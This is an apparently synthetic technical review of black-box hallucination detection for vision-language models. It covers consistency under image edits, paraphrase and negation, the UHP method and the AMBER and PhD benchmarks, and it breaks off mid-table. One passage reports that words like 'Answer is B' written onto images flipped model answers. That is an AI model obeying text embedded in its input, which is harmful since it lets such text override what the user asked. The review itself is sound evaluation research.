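# Black-box hallucination detection in vision-language models by consistency under image changes, rewording and negation

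## What the detector must decide and what it can observe

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Some of its answers have no support in the image. For example, it may report a dog where there is none or describe a blue car as red. Researchers call these answers hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a separate program that estimates how likely each answer is to be a hallucination. A black-box detector has access only to the VLM's text answers. It usually repeats the request in altered form and compares the answers.

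A VLM might be shown a photograph of a living room, asked "Is there a cat on the sofa?", and answer "yes". In the notation of *UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026), the input is an image I and a yes/no question Q, and the VLM's reply maps to a number â, which is 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". The benchmark supplies a label a*, coded the same way. A hallucination has occurred when â ≠ a*. The detector has to predict whether the two differ without having a* at the time of use.

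This definition differs a little from the ordinary meaning of hallucination. If a VLM is asked whether there is a cat on a sofa, a "yes" when the sofa is empty is a hallucination in the usual sense, but the definition also counts a "no" when the cat is there, which most people would call an oversight. A lucky guess counts as correct, and so does an answer that agrees with a mistaken label. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone with a perfect detector could answer every question correctly by flipping the answers it flagged. Any success a detector has must therefore come from information that the VLM's first answer left out, either in its further replies or in labelled examples of its past mistakes.

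### Three kinds of detector

Detectors differ in the information they need. Reference-based detectors check the answer against something outside the VLM, such as human annotations, a knowledge base or another vision model that finds the objects in the picture. White-box detectors use the VLM's internal signals: the probabilities it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word), its attention patterns, or its hidden states, which are the numbers passed between its layers. Black-box detectors use only the VLM's answers.

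References work where they exist, as they probably do for a cat. But *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) points out that one well-known object-checking method covers only the 80 object classes of a standard image collection, and that for a new subject, such as breaking news, there may be neither an annotation nor a second model with the relevant knowledge.

Detectors that can't use a model's internal signals are probably less accurate for it. Li, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, compared several detectors on VLMs of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The best was a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states with labelled examples. When judging single sentences in longer descriptions, methods that compared sampled answers fell short of the probe by roughly 15%.

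Someone who reaches a VLM through an API, a web service that accepts an input and returns an output, cannot run that probe. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, note that such a user lacks the training data, the model's features and gradients, and any way to retrain it. The provider may also limit the number of queries. Token probabilities are a borderline case because providers can change whether they expose them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, report that GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities when they ran their experiments but did by the time they published. A detector that uses only the model's answers works with or without these probabilities, and it is the only option when the user has neither the probabilities nor a reference.

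Papers use "black-box" in different senses. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, call a method grey-box if it uses token probabilities and black-box if it needs only text. Khan and Fu assume that a black-box user can probably still get raw confidence scores for the candidate answers. They use those scores as a baseline, though their own method only counts answers. "Black-box" results from different papers may therefore depend on different levels of access to the model.

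One could ask the VLM how confident it is, since its answer would also be text. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found the models severely overconfident, usually rating their own responses as correct even when the prompt mentioned hallucination.

### Unsure, inconsistent and wrong

The approach assumes that an unsure model will change its answer when the input changes but its meaning does not. Manakul and colleagues explain the underlying idea with a text example. A language model puts most of its probability on "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a", but after "John Smith is a" the distribution is flat, so repeated samples will name different professions.

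Suppose a VLM answering a yes/no question about an image gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and always returns the likelier answer. If asked the same question ten times, it returns "yes" ten times. Slightly darkening the image or rewording the question may lower that probability to 0.48, which changes the answer to "no". If the probability had started at 0.98, the same change would leave the answer at "yes". Zhang and colleagues compare this to a short-sighted person who names an object with glasses on and again with glasses off. If the two answers match, the person was fairly sure.

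All of this works only if the changes preserve the meaning. If the altered question has a different meaning, or the altered image no longer shows the cat, a different answer may be correct and gives no information about the original answer.

Uncertainty, inconsistency and error are easy to confuse. A model is uncertain when it spreads its probability over several possible answers, but a black-box detector cannot see those probabilities. A model is inconsistent when its replies differ across equivalent inputs, and wrong when its answer does not match the image. A black-box detector observes inconsistency and treats it as a sign of uncertainty, which it then uses to predict error, though both inferences are imperfect.

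Khan and Fu have evidence on both steps. They put up to five rephrasings of each question to BLIP, a small VLM. More consistent answers were more often high-confidence, but many were still low-confidence, so consistency and confidence rank the questions differently. Confidence was strongly linked to accuracy on questions like those BLIP had trained on, where accuracy was nearly perfect on the most confident 60%. On questions that people had written to trip models up, and on questions that needed outside knowledge, BLIP still got about 40% of the most confident half wrong. It gave many confident wrong answers to the tricky questions and many unconfident right answers to the outside-knowledge questions. More consistent answers still tended to be more accurate on all three datasets, though the link was weakest on the tricky questions, so the premise holds as a tendency.

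Farquhar and colleagues make the same distinction for language models without images. They reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct gene mutation and sometimes an incorrect one, under identical instructions. The term excludes cases where a model is wrong in the same way every time, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. They say their method addresses confabulations but does not help with these consistent errors.

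The word "consistency" can be confusing because it has two meanings. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hallucination in language models, defines a model as consistent if every response it gives belongs to the set of acceptable ones, which amounts to correctness. In work on black-box detection, the term means only that the replies agree with one another, and they can agree on something false.

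### From resampling to negation

The earliest of these methods worked on text alone. Manakul and colleagues took a passage written by GPT-3, sampled 20 more from the same prompt at a temperature (randomness setting) of 1.0, and scored each sentence of the original by how well the samples supported it. They tried five ways of measuring support, ranging from word counts to asking another language model. Because the input stayed the same, all the variation came from random sampling.

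Khan and Fu applied the idea to images in April 2024, but changed the question instead. They gave the VLM's answer and the image to a smaller model, which generated questions that should lead to that answer. They then asked the VLM these questions and counted how often it gave the same answer. Many of the generated questions were not true rephrasings, but the count was still informative.

Later that year Zhang and colleagues changed both inputs at once. They blurred the image by increasing amounts, had a language model reword the question with increasing freedom, and paired mild blur with mild rewording and strong with strong. They then computed a single entropy from all the answers, which is low when the answers share a meaning and high when their meanings differ. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the method flags a hallucination. They present this as the first uncertainty-based framework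 for detecting hallucination in VLMs, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Khan and Fu's earlier paper.

Unique Hallucination Pattern (UHP) Detection, which Ezzati and colleagues published in August 2026, differs from this line of work in two ways. First, it keeps replies to altered images separate from replies to reworded text, and passes several measures of agreement to a small trained classifier instead of merging them into one score. Second, it adds negation by rewriting the question as a claim, "There is a cat on the sofa", and as its opposite, "There is no cat on the sofa", and asking the VLM whether each is true. A model that replies "True" to both has made at least one mistake, whatever the picture shows.

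They abandon the single score because wrong answers can be stable and right ones unstable. They show a correct response with high measured inconsistency and a hallucinated one with high consistency. A detector that flags unstable answers using one score and one threshold would misclassify both. They also argue that some wrong answers stay consistent under rewording but not under image changes, while others stay consistent under image changes but not under negation.

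A merged score hides such differences. Suppose a detector collects ten replies to altered images and ten to reworded statements. If five of the first ten flip and none of the second, a quarter of all replies have flipped, the same as if the five flips were spread across both sets. Separate measures preserve the distinction. Whether it helps to tell right answers from wrong ones has to be tested, and no number of measures will detect a wrong answer that stays consistent under every change tried.

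UHP trains a classifier, so unlike the earlier methods it needs labelled questions for each VLM it checks. Khan and Fu had asked that a black-box method work without a held-out set of labelled questions or a large number of model calls for training.

### The two benchmarks

Those labels come from two public collections of yes/no questions, AMBER and PhD. Ezzati and colleagues drew 2,000 questions from each, half labeled "yes" and half labeled "no".

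Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, chose 1,004 clear photographs, partly from a test set without public annotations, to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. Human annotators recorded the visible objects, their attributes, and which objects touch. They also listed objects that are absent but that a model might well imagine from the scene. Fixed templates turn these records into 14,216 questions:

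| Type | Questions | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 4,924 | Is there a {object} in this image? |
| Attribute (state, number, action) | 7,628 | Is the {object} {state} in this image? |
| Relation | 1,664 | Is there direct contact between the {object 1} and {object 2} in this image? |

Every existence question asks about an absent object, so its label is always "no" and the only possible error is a false "yes". In a sample with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels, all the "yes" items must come from attribute and relation questions. A detector given the wording could exploit this pattern without learning anything about hallucination. UHP's classifier receives only agreement rates, so it at least cannot use the wording directly.

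*PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is a larger, more adversarial benchmark, with 102,564 questions on five tasks: recognising objects, attributes, sentiment and position, and counting. Each question is based on an item chosen to mislead the model about that image. For a photograph of a black motorcycle followed by a red bus, the "no" question is "Is the motorcycle in the image red?", and the matching "yes" question asks whether it is black.

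The same questions are asked in several modes. In the base mode, the question stands alone. In two others, it follows a passage of text that is either loosely inaccurate or directly contradicts the image. In one example, the model is given a few lines about zebras grazing with giraffes, followed by a picture of giraffes. It is told to follow the image if the two disagree, then asked whether there is a zebra. The last mode uses 750 generated images that defy common sense, such as a car with square wheels.

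Misleading text greatly reduces accuracy. Liu and colleagues score a model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on "yes" questions and its accuracy on "no" questions. On object questions, Qwen-VL, the best open model in their 2024 test, scored 0.784 without context and 0.253 with contradictory context.

Ezzati and colleagues describe PhD as having four categories: object, attribute, multimodal conflict and counter-common-sense. Their wording is close to that of *From Pixels to Tokens* (2024), which divides an earlier version of the dataset into object and attribute questions, conflict questions and counter-common-sense questions. The conflict category corresponds to the modes with added text. Only 1,500 of the 102,564 questions use the counter-common-sense images, so a simple random sample of 2,000 questions would contain about 29 of them.

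Both benchmarks also show that many VLMs are biased towards answering "yes". On PhD, where exactly half the correct answers are "yes", Liu and colleagues found that ten open models answered "yes" 69% of the time on average, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. When a model has this bias, most of its errors are false claims that something is there.

### Two measures of ranking

A detector normally returns a risk score, and somebody must then decide how high a score is too high. Two measures judge the scores before anyone sets that threshold. Suppose a VLM has given five answers, two of them wrong, and two detectors have scored them:

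| Answer | Truth | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | right | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | right | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | right | 0.1 | 0.1 |

AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong and three right answers make six pairs. Detector A scores wrong answer 1 above all three right answers and wrong answer 4 above only one, so it orders four of the six pairs correctly, or 67%. Detector B also orders four correctly. Random scores would average 50%.

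AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives more weight to the top of the list. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that the detector has flagged. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list from the highest score and average the precision at each wrong answer. Detector A ranks the wrong answers first and fourth, with precision 1/1 and 2/4, and scores 75%. Detector B ranks them second and third, with precision 1/2 and 2/3, and scores 58%. Someone with time to check only one answer would do better with A, even though both detectors have the same AUC-ROC.

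The chance level of AUC-PR is the share of wrong answers, 40% in this example, so it varies between datasets. In the experiments of Li, Geng and colleagues, one detector scored 50.05% on a set where chance was 48.73%, barely above chance. Another scored 37.22% on a set where chance was 29.29%, a lower score but a larger improvement over chance. Balancing the "yes" and "no" labels in the UHP samples does not make the chance level 50%, because chance depends on how often the VLM was wrong, which differs from one VLM to the next.

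## Choosing image changes that keep the answer the same

UHP makes N altered copies of the original image I. The changes vary the pixels from copy to copy and should leave the correct answer the same. The VLM then judges one fixed statement, such as "There is a cat on the sofa", against each copy, and the detector compares the N replies with the VLM's original answer.

Ezzati and colleagues use ten copies of the image, each with a different edit. They compared edited images with their originals using a measure of scene-composition similarity that Haque and colleagues proposed in 2025, which scores how closely two images match in structure and layout, and kept the edits that scored high. They show all ten edits on one example photograph, with a score for each, but don't state a cut-off for a high score.

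With two paraphrases of each statement, using ten altered images instead of two raised AUC-ROC on AMBER from 73.1% to 76.6% for InstructBLIP-7B, from 81.7% to 85.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 76.4% to 81.0% for InternVL-4B. The test set has only 400 questions, so a difference of a point or less may be due to chance, but all three models improved overall.

VL-Uncertainty, the 2024 method that merges everything into one entropy, edits images only with Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. It applies the blur at five strengths, with radii of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Zhang and colleagues argue that blurring doesn't add or remove objects or change their positions, colours or shapes.

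They grade the strength of the changes because a model given five equally hard inputs may get all five wrong in the same way, and the matching answers then look like confidence. Inputs that run from easy to hard are more likely to show where the answer changes. They tested this by shuffling which reworded question went with which blurred image, so that mild blur could be paired with heavy rewording. Detection accuracy fell from 82% to between 73% and 76%.

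### Validity depends on the question

Whether an edit preserves the answer depends on the question. Mirroring a photograph does not change whether it contains a cat, but it reverses the answer to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" The table below covers some common edits. Its entries are based on reasoning about what each edit does to the picture, and nobody has measured them.

| Edit | Is there a cat? | Is the bus red? | Are there five cups? | Is the cup left of the plate? | Does the sign say "Exit"? |
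|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | Safe unless the cat is tiny | Safe | Risky if the cups are small or overlap | Safe | Breaks on small print |
| Mirroring | Safe | Safe | Safe | Reverses the answer | Reverses the letters |
| Greyscale | Safe | Removes the evidence | Safe | Safe | Usually safe |
| Cropping the edges | Safe if the cat stays in | Safe if the bus stays in | Breaks if a cup is cut off | Safe if both stay in | Breaks if letters are cut off |
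| Slight exposure shift | Safe | Risky for very dark or pale colours | Safe | Safe | Usually safe |
| Rotation by a few degrees | Safe | Safe | Risky near the corners | Safe unless one is almost above the other | Usually safe |

An invalid edit biases the consistency score against VLMs that read the image correctly. Suppose the cup is to the left of the plate, the VLM's answer states this, and two of the ten copies are mirrored. An accurate VLM will reject the statement on those two copies, so its agreement drops to eight out of ten and its correct answer looks unreliable. A VLM that ignores the image and always answers "yes" will score ten out of ten.

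Greyscale fails differently because it removes the information needed to tell whether the bus is red. The VLM has to guess from what buses usually look like, so its reply gives little evidence of how well it perceived the original image.

A similarity score for the whole image cannot detect these cases because it compares the two images without using the question. An edit gets the same score whether the question is about the bus's colour or its presence. A greyscale copy keeps every edge and position, so a measure of structure would probably rate it as nearly identical to the original. Trimming a narrow strip from one side also leaves most of the picture unchanged, even if the fifth cup was in that strip.

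The risk that an image change will alter the correct answer therefore depends on the benchmark. Mirroring should preserve nearly all of AMBER's answers, because its question templates do not mention left or right. Some of PhD's position questions may mention them, so mirroring could change those answers. Greyscale conversion could also affect PhD's colour questions, and cropping could affect its counting questions.

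Researchers disagree about which edits are harmless. Zhang and colleagues class rotation, shifting and cropping as changes of meaning. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) treat all three as preserving meaning, including rotations of 30 degrees, though they concede that rotation and shifting can affect questions about spatial relations. Both positions are defensible for some questions, so it makes more sense to approve each edit for specific types of question than for all questions.

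A developer can check the edits with the labelled questions that UHP already needs for training, by comparing the VLM's accuracy on the edited copies with its accuracy on the originals for each question type. If an edit sharply lowers accuracy on colour questions but not on object questions, it has probably removed the evidence of colour, and the developer should stop using that edit for colour questions.

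### Do meaning-preserving edits work better?

Zhang and colleagues tested the principle by replacing blur with eleven other edits. They ran LLaVA1.5-7B, a small open VLM, on the 218 free-form questions in the MM-Vet benchmark and measured how often the detector correctly classified answers as hallucinated or sound.

Blur scored highest, at 82.1%. The other six edits classed as meaning-preserving (sharpening, two kinds of pixel noise, random black pixels, and brightness and contrast changes) scored from 71.6% to 74.3%. The five classed as meaning-changing scored from 64.7% to 72.0%. Erasing random squares scored lowest and cropping second lowest, which makes sense because both can remove what the question is about.

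The results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that preserving meaning is what matters. Scores in the two groups overlap. Shifting the image, which they class as meaning-changing, scored about the same as adding salt-and-pepper noise and slightly better than changing the contrast. Cropping combined with blur, also classed as meaning-changing, reached 76.2%, higher than every meaning-preserving edit except blur. With blur left out, the averages are about 73% for meaning-preserving edits and 69% for meaning-changing ones, a difference of eight or nine questions out of 218.

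Rewording the question alone scored 74.3%. The 82.1% for blur came from blurring the image and rewording the question together, and the other edits were presumably also combined with rewording. If so, none of those other edits improved on rewording alone.

Even the result for blur is sensitive to the radii used. Narrowing the range from 0.6–1.4 to 0.6–1.0 lowered accuracy to 74.3%, a difference of 17 questions. Weaker blur gave 75.7% and stronger blur 76.2%. The chosen setting scored highest in every such comparison, but these comparisons used the same 218 questions as the method's headline result for this model, so some of its lead may come from choosing the best setting after seeing the results. The experiment provides good evidence for avoiding edits that delete content, but much weaker evidence for preferring blur to other mild edits.

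### How often answers flip

An edit is useful to a detector only if it changes some answers, preferably the wrong ones. Wani and colleagues measured answer flips for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open VLM, on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding. They took the model's most probable option as its answer, so random sampling did not cause any of the flips.

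| Edit | Copies per image | Copies that flipped | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of up to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping by up to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Shrinking to 90% and resizing back | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Shrinking and padding | 2 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Rotation by 30° either way | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Writing "Answer is B" or similar on the image | up to 3 | 19.2% | 23.9% |
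| All edits, including two further overlays | roughly 24 to 30 | 7.9% | 37.6% |

The last two columns measure different things. The 37.6% figure is the share of images for which at least one of two dozen or more copies changed the answer, and it would rise with more copies per image. The chance that any one copy changes the answer is about 8%. The larger figure also includes the written overlays, which a detector should not use. Random letters in the same place changed the answer for 6.4% of copies and an empty box for 4.3%, so most of the overlays' effect came from the model reading the words as an instruction.

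Flips also cluster in a minority of unstable image-question pairs, a pattern that is necessary for detection. If each shifted copy had an independent 6.2% chance of flipping, about 40% of images would have at least one flip among their eight copies. Only 16.8% did, and in those images about three of the eight copies flipped.

Their counts of right and wrong answers before and after each edit give an estimate of how well that instability tracks error. For shifts, about 60% of the flips started from a wrong answer, although only 38% of all answers were wrong. For rotations, the figure was about 54%. A flip is therefore modest evidence of error. The same counts imply that roughly nine out of ten wrong answers did not flip under any given shift.

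These were multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer can flip to another wrong one. Wani and colleagues also tried POPE, a yes/no test of whether an object is present, which is closer to UHP's setting. The edits pushed the model towards "no" on this test. After an edit, the model often stopped reporting an object that was not in the picture, but it also began to miss objects that were there. A detector would register flips from "yes" to "no" in both cases.

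A further test on 100 photographs used edits that cannot move anything in the image, to rule out changes in the correct answer. Blur flipped 8.0% of answers, JPEG compression 7.4%, motion blur 4.3% and pixel noise 2.9%. Brightness and contrast changes flipped at most 1.8%. On this small sample, a detector that relied on brightness changes alone would have had few flipped answers to use.

Stronger models also change their answers when an image changes slightly. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used physics questions from M3CoT, a benchmark that requires several steps of reasoning about a picture, and made the images slightly brighter or darker, by 0.45 to 0.65 EV. One EV is a doubling of the light, so the brightened images had 37% to 57% more light.

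| Model | Accuracy on original images | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

Each image had 15 altered versions, and the flip rate appears to count an image once if any of the 15 changed the answer. Jung and colleagues mention 41 flips for GPT-5.5, which at 9.6% corresponds to about 427 images. If the rate were per query, 15 queries per image would give over 600 flips. The chance that a single altered copy flips GPT-5.5's answer could thus be as low as 0.6%, if only one of the 15 copies changed the answer for each unstable image. A detector that uses ten copies, or two, would find fewer flips than the reported rate suggests.

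The accuracy column shows that flagging every answer that flips would cause many false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 got 8.2% of the original images wrong, but its answers flipped on 21.7%. Even if every wrong answer flipped, more than 60% of the flagged answers would have been right. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives at least 29%. As a model gets fewer questions wrong, flips on right answers make up a larger share of the alarms, so a detector has to consider how many copies flipped, not just whether one did.

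The flip rate depends on the task as well as the model. In a separate set of tests, the same exposure shift flipped Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on 42.7% of the physics questions but on 19.1% of questions about scenes with robots. Jung and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, which gives a small change more chance to affect the answer. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote identical text for both versions of an image until it chose "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and then reached different answers. This is less likely with a one-word True or False, so UHP's flip rates may well be lower.

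In their study, the model's margin of confidence on the original image hardly predicted whether its answer would flip, which suggests that flips don't happen simply because the model was close to undecided from the start. Its uncertainty showed up at particular words as it generated text. The gap between its two most likely next words was under 0.3 at 93% of the points where the two texts diverged, compared with 12% of other points.

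Different models tended to flip on the same questions. Of GPT-5.5's 41 flips, 31 were on questions that also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 20 expected by chance. A flip is therefore partly a sign that the question is hard, whichever model answers it.

It isn't clear that larger models flip less. Among the four models above, the more accurate ones flipped less, but Wani and colleagues found no such improvement when they compared models within the same family. Between the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3, accuracy rose, but the share of images with at least one flip also rose, from 47% to 67%. A developer who changes to a larger VLM should measure the flip rate again.

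### When the model moves and the answer does not

A True or False reply shows which answer the model gave the higher probability, but not how much higher. Suppose a VLM gives True a probability of 0.98 on the original image and 0.60 on a darkened copy. It replies True both times, so a black-box detector records perfect agreement despite the large drop in confidence.

Wani and colleagues looked for such hidden movement in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent an input in its last layer. They compared how far an edit moved the embedding with the typical distance between the embeddings of two unrelated images. In Qwen3-VL-2B, shifts, crops and changes of scale moved the embedding by 4% to 6% of that distance, rotation moved it by 9%, and text overlays moved it by 78%.

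About four-fifths of the overlaid copies kept the original answer, so much of this movement probably occurred without a flip, though the averages do not separate copies that flipped from those that did not. The 78% figure is also unusually high, as Gemma-3-4B moved by about 18% on the same measure. For the mild edits that a detector would use, the movement was small in both models.

Answers that stay the same across every edit can still differ in how harsh an edit they would survive. Only white-box access can show directly how close an answer was to changing, but applying edits of increasing strength, as Zhang and colleagues do with blur, gives a partial indication, because answers that are closer to changing should change under milder edits. Wani and colleagues did not test whether hidden movement predicts wrong answers, so it may not help detection even where it can be measured.

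### Separating the edit from random decoding

A VLM that samples its words at random can also change its answer when the input stays the same. If it gives True a probability of 0.8, ten requests with the same image will return False about twice. Ten requests with ten altered images may also return False twice, even if the edits had no effect.

The simplest remedy is fixed decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely word, so any flip comes from the edit. Jung and colleagues did this for the two open models, and rerunning one complete setting reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly. For the closed models, they could use fixed decoding only where the provider offered it, and they describe no repeat run on the unedited images. Ordinary variation between runs may therefore explain some of the flips by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and some of the difference between the two models.

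Zhang and colleagues raise the temperature when they collect their five answers, so their entropy reflects both the edits and the sampling. Ezzati and colleagues give no temperature for the VLMs in their description of the experiments, so it is unclear how much of UHP's signal comes from the altered images.

Where sampling is unavoidable, its effect on the uncertainty score has to be measured. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records how often a score, such as semantic entropy, rises after an edit to the input. It also measures how often a useless score would rise, instead of assuming half the time. For this baseline, it splits the answers sampled for the same clean input into two halves and records how often the score is higher in the second half than in the first. A score counts as responding to the edit only if it rises more often than this baseline.

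The baseline can be well below 50% because ties do not count as rises. Suppose 60% of inputs get the same score in both halves, perhaps because every answer was identical. The other 40% split evenly between rises and falls, so sampling alone raises the score for 20% of inputs. An edit that raises the score for 35% therefore has a real effect, though a comparison with 50% would suggest it has none.

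VLM-UQBench also puts VL-Uncertainty next to the most direct control, which is to draw answers to the unaltered input with the same sampler and compute semantic entropy from those. The task was to tell clean inputs from inputs that human annotators had marked as uncertain, using photographs and questions from blind people. The figures are AUC-ROC, with chance at 0.50:

| Model | Source of uncertainty | VL-Uncertainty | Same sampler, no edits |
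|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Question | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Both together | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Image | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Question | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Both together | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Blurring and rewording never beat plain resampling, and on Gemini 3.8 Flash they did clearly worse. The benchmark's main version of semantic entropy, which also keeps the input unchanged but samples answers differently, scored 0.85, 0.89 and 0.80 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The sampling method affected the scores more than blurring and rewording did.

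This task differs from UHP's because a model can answer correctly about a blurred photograph and wrongly about a clear one. Zhang and colleagues, who did measure hallucination, found that blur and rewording together raised accuracy to 82.1%, from 72.5% for semantic entropy without edits. But they made this comparison on the 218 questions where their settings look best. Wang and colleagues also report that changes in uncertainty scores were only weakly related to whether an edit had turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

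Anyone building a detector can run the same control on a few hundred questions. For each question, they ask about the unedited image as many times as there are altered copies, at the same temperature, and count the disagreements in both sets. If ten altered copies produce three disagreements on average and ten repeats with the unedited image produce two, the edits account for one. The other two come from sampling variation, which may still help to detect errors, since the earliest text-only methods relied on it entirely. But measuring sampling variation doesn't require edits, which risk changing the correct answer.

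## Writing the statement, its negation and their paraphrases

UHP also varies the text while the image stays the same. Whatever the VLM answered, Ezzati and colleagues have Phi-2, a small text-only language model, write two statements for each question. It writes an affirmative one as if the answer were yes ("There is a cat on the sofa") and a negated one as if the answer were no ("There is no cat on the sofa").

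Phi-2 then paraphrases each statement up to four times. The VLM receives each version with the image and an instruction to check the claim and reply True or False.

Using claims instead of questions avoids ambiguous answers to negations. The reply "no" to "Is there no cat on the sofa?" can mean either that there is no cat or that there is one. The reply "false" to "There is no cat on the sofa" can only mean that there is a cat.

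### Four ways to paraphrase

Handwritten templates and worked examples in the prompt steer Phi-2 towards four operations. Applied to the cat on the sofa, they might give:

| Operation | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | There is a cat on the couch. | There is no cat on the couch. |
| Restructured syntax | On the sofa there is a cat. | On the sofa there is no cat. |
| Rephrased phrases | The sofa has a cat on it. | The sofa has no cat on it. |
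| Neutral modifiers | There is clearly a cat on the sofa. | There is clearly no cat on the sofa. |

These operations can also produce sentences with a slightly different meaning. The allowed syntax changes include cleft constructions, such as "It is a cat that is on the sofa". The negated form, "It is not a cat that is on the sofa", implies that something else is there, so an accurate VLM might reject it when the sofa is empty.

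Ezzati and colleagues count "clearly" and "visible" as neutral, which they usually are in an affirmative statement. But if a cat on the sofa is half hidden under a blanket, "There is a cat on the sofa" and "There is no clearly visible cat on the sofa" are both true, so a VLM that accepts both has made no mistake.

Adding words to a question can change a VLM's answer even when the meaning stays the same. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reworded multiple-choice questions for 22 VLMs and measured how often the answer stayed the same, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means it never changed. Turning the question into an instruction gave 0.78, shortening it gave 0.73, and padding it with phrases like "in the presented picture" gave 0.63. With two options, 0.63 means about 82% of answers stayed the same.

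The number of paraphrases mattered little in UHP's tests on AMBER. Using four paraphrases per statement instead of two changed AUC-ROC by −1.0 to +1.4 points, depending on the VLM and the number of altered images. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the detector seems to gain more from altered images than from extra paraphrases.

### Four patterns of reply

A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they cannot both be false. A VLM's replies to the two can combine in four ways:

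| "There is a cat on the sofa" | "There is no cat on the sofa" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | Coherent: the VLM reports a cat |
| False | True | Coherent: the VLM reports no cat |
| True | True | One reply is wrong; suggests a bias to agree |
| False | False | One reply is wrong; suggests a bias to deny |

A True/True or False/False pair doesn't show which of the two replies is wrong. If the VLM first answered "yes" and then gave True/True, the cat may well be in the image, and the wrong reply may be the one about its absence.

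Both patterns can also arise without bias. A VLM that ignores the word "no" treats the statement and its negation as the same claim, so it answers True/True if it judges that the picture contains a cat and False/False if it doesn't.

Negation cannot expose an error that the VLM makes consistently. If the VLM mistakes a striped cushion for a cat, it will accept "There is a cat on the sofa" and reject "There is no cat on the sofa". The two answers are consistent, and paraphrasing the statements will probably not change them.

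A VLM's replies can also be consistent when its probabilities are not. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, point out that the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. They prove that a language model's probabilities for the two sentences themselves don't add up to 1 whenever other sentences have nonzero probability. Their proof doesn't apply directly to True/False replies, but a VLM evaluates the two statements separately, so its probabilities of True for them may still not add up to 1. It might give True a probability of 0.95 for the statement that the cat is present and 0.45 for the statement that it is absent. These add up to 1.4, which shows a lean towards agreeing, but the more likely replies are still True to the first and False to the second, which are consistent.

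Some older VLMs accept most false statements. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-chat false statements, such as that a couch was above a teddy bear, and asked for TRUE or FALSE. LLaVA accepted 78% of them and Qwen 75%. In a second test, Thube took true statements and swapped "left" for "right" or "above" for "below", which should have changed every verdict. LLaVA changed its verdict in 1.2% of cases and Qwen in 3.1%. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, this test probably used fewer than a hundred statement pairs per model, but the effect is far too large to be chance.

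Whether a model is biased towards "yes" or "no" depends on its training. In the tests reported in *VaPR* (2025), ordinary fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" even when the right answer was "no". Further training on preferred and rejected answers shifted the models towards saying "no" more often than "yes". Updating a model with this kind of training could turn many True/True replies into False/False.

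Text-only language models also tend to answer "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), they favoured the word itself, whether or not it meant disagreeing with the claim. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency was strongest when the model lacked the relevant knowledge, and that an "I don't know" option reduced it. If VLMs behave the same way, False/False may indicate questions that they cannot answer. But a preference for the word "no" may not carry over to UHP, where the model answers True or False.

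### Negations and contraries

The four patterns have these meanings only if the second statement is the negation of the first, meaning that it is true exactly when the first is false. Language models can easily write a contrary instead. Two statements are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, "The sofa is empty" is a contrary of "There is a cat on the sofa", because both are false if only a dog is lying there.

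| Statement | True negation | Contrary | Picture in which the statement and its contrary are both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cups are red | Not all cups are red | No cups are red | Three red cups and two blue ones |
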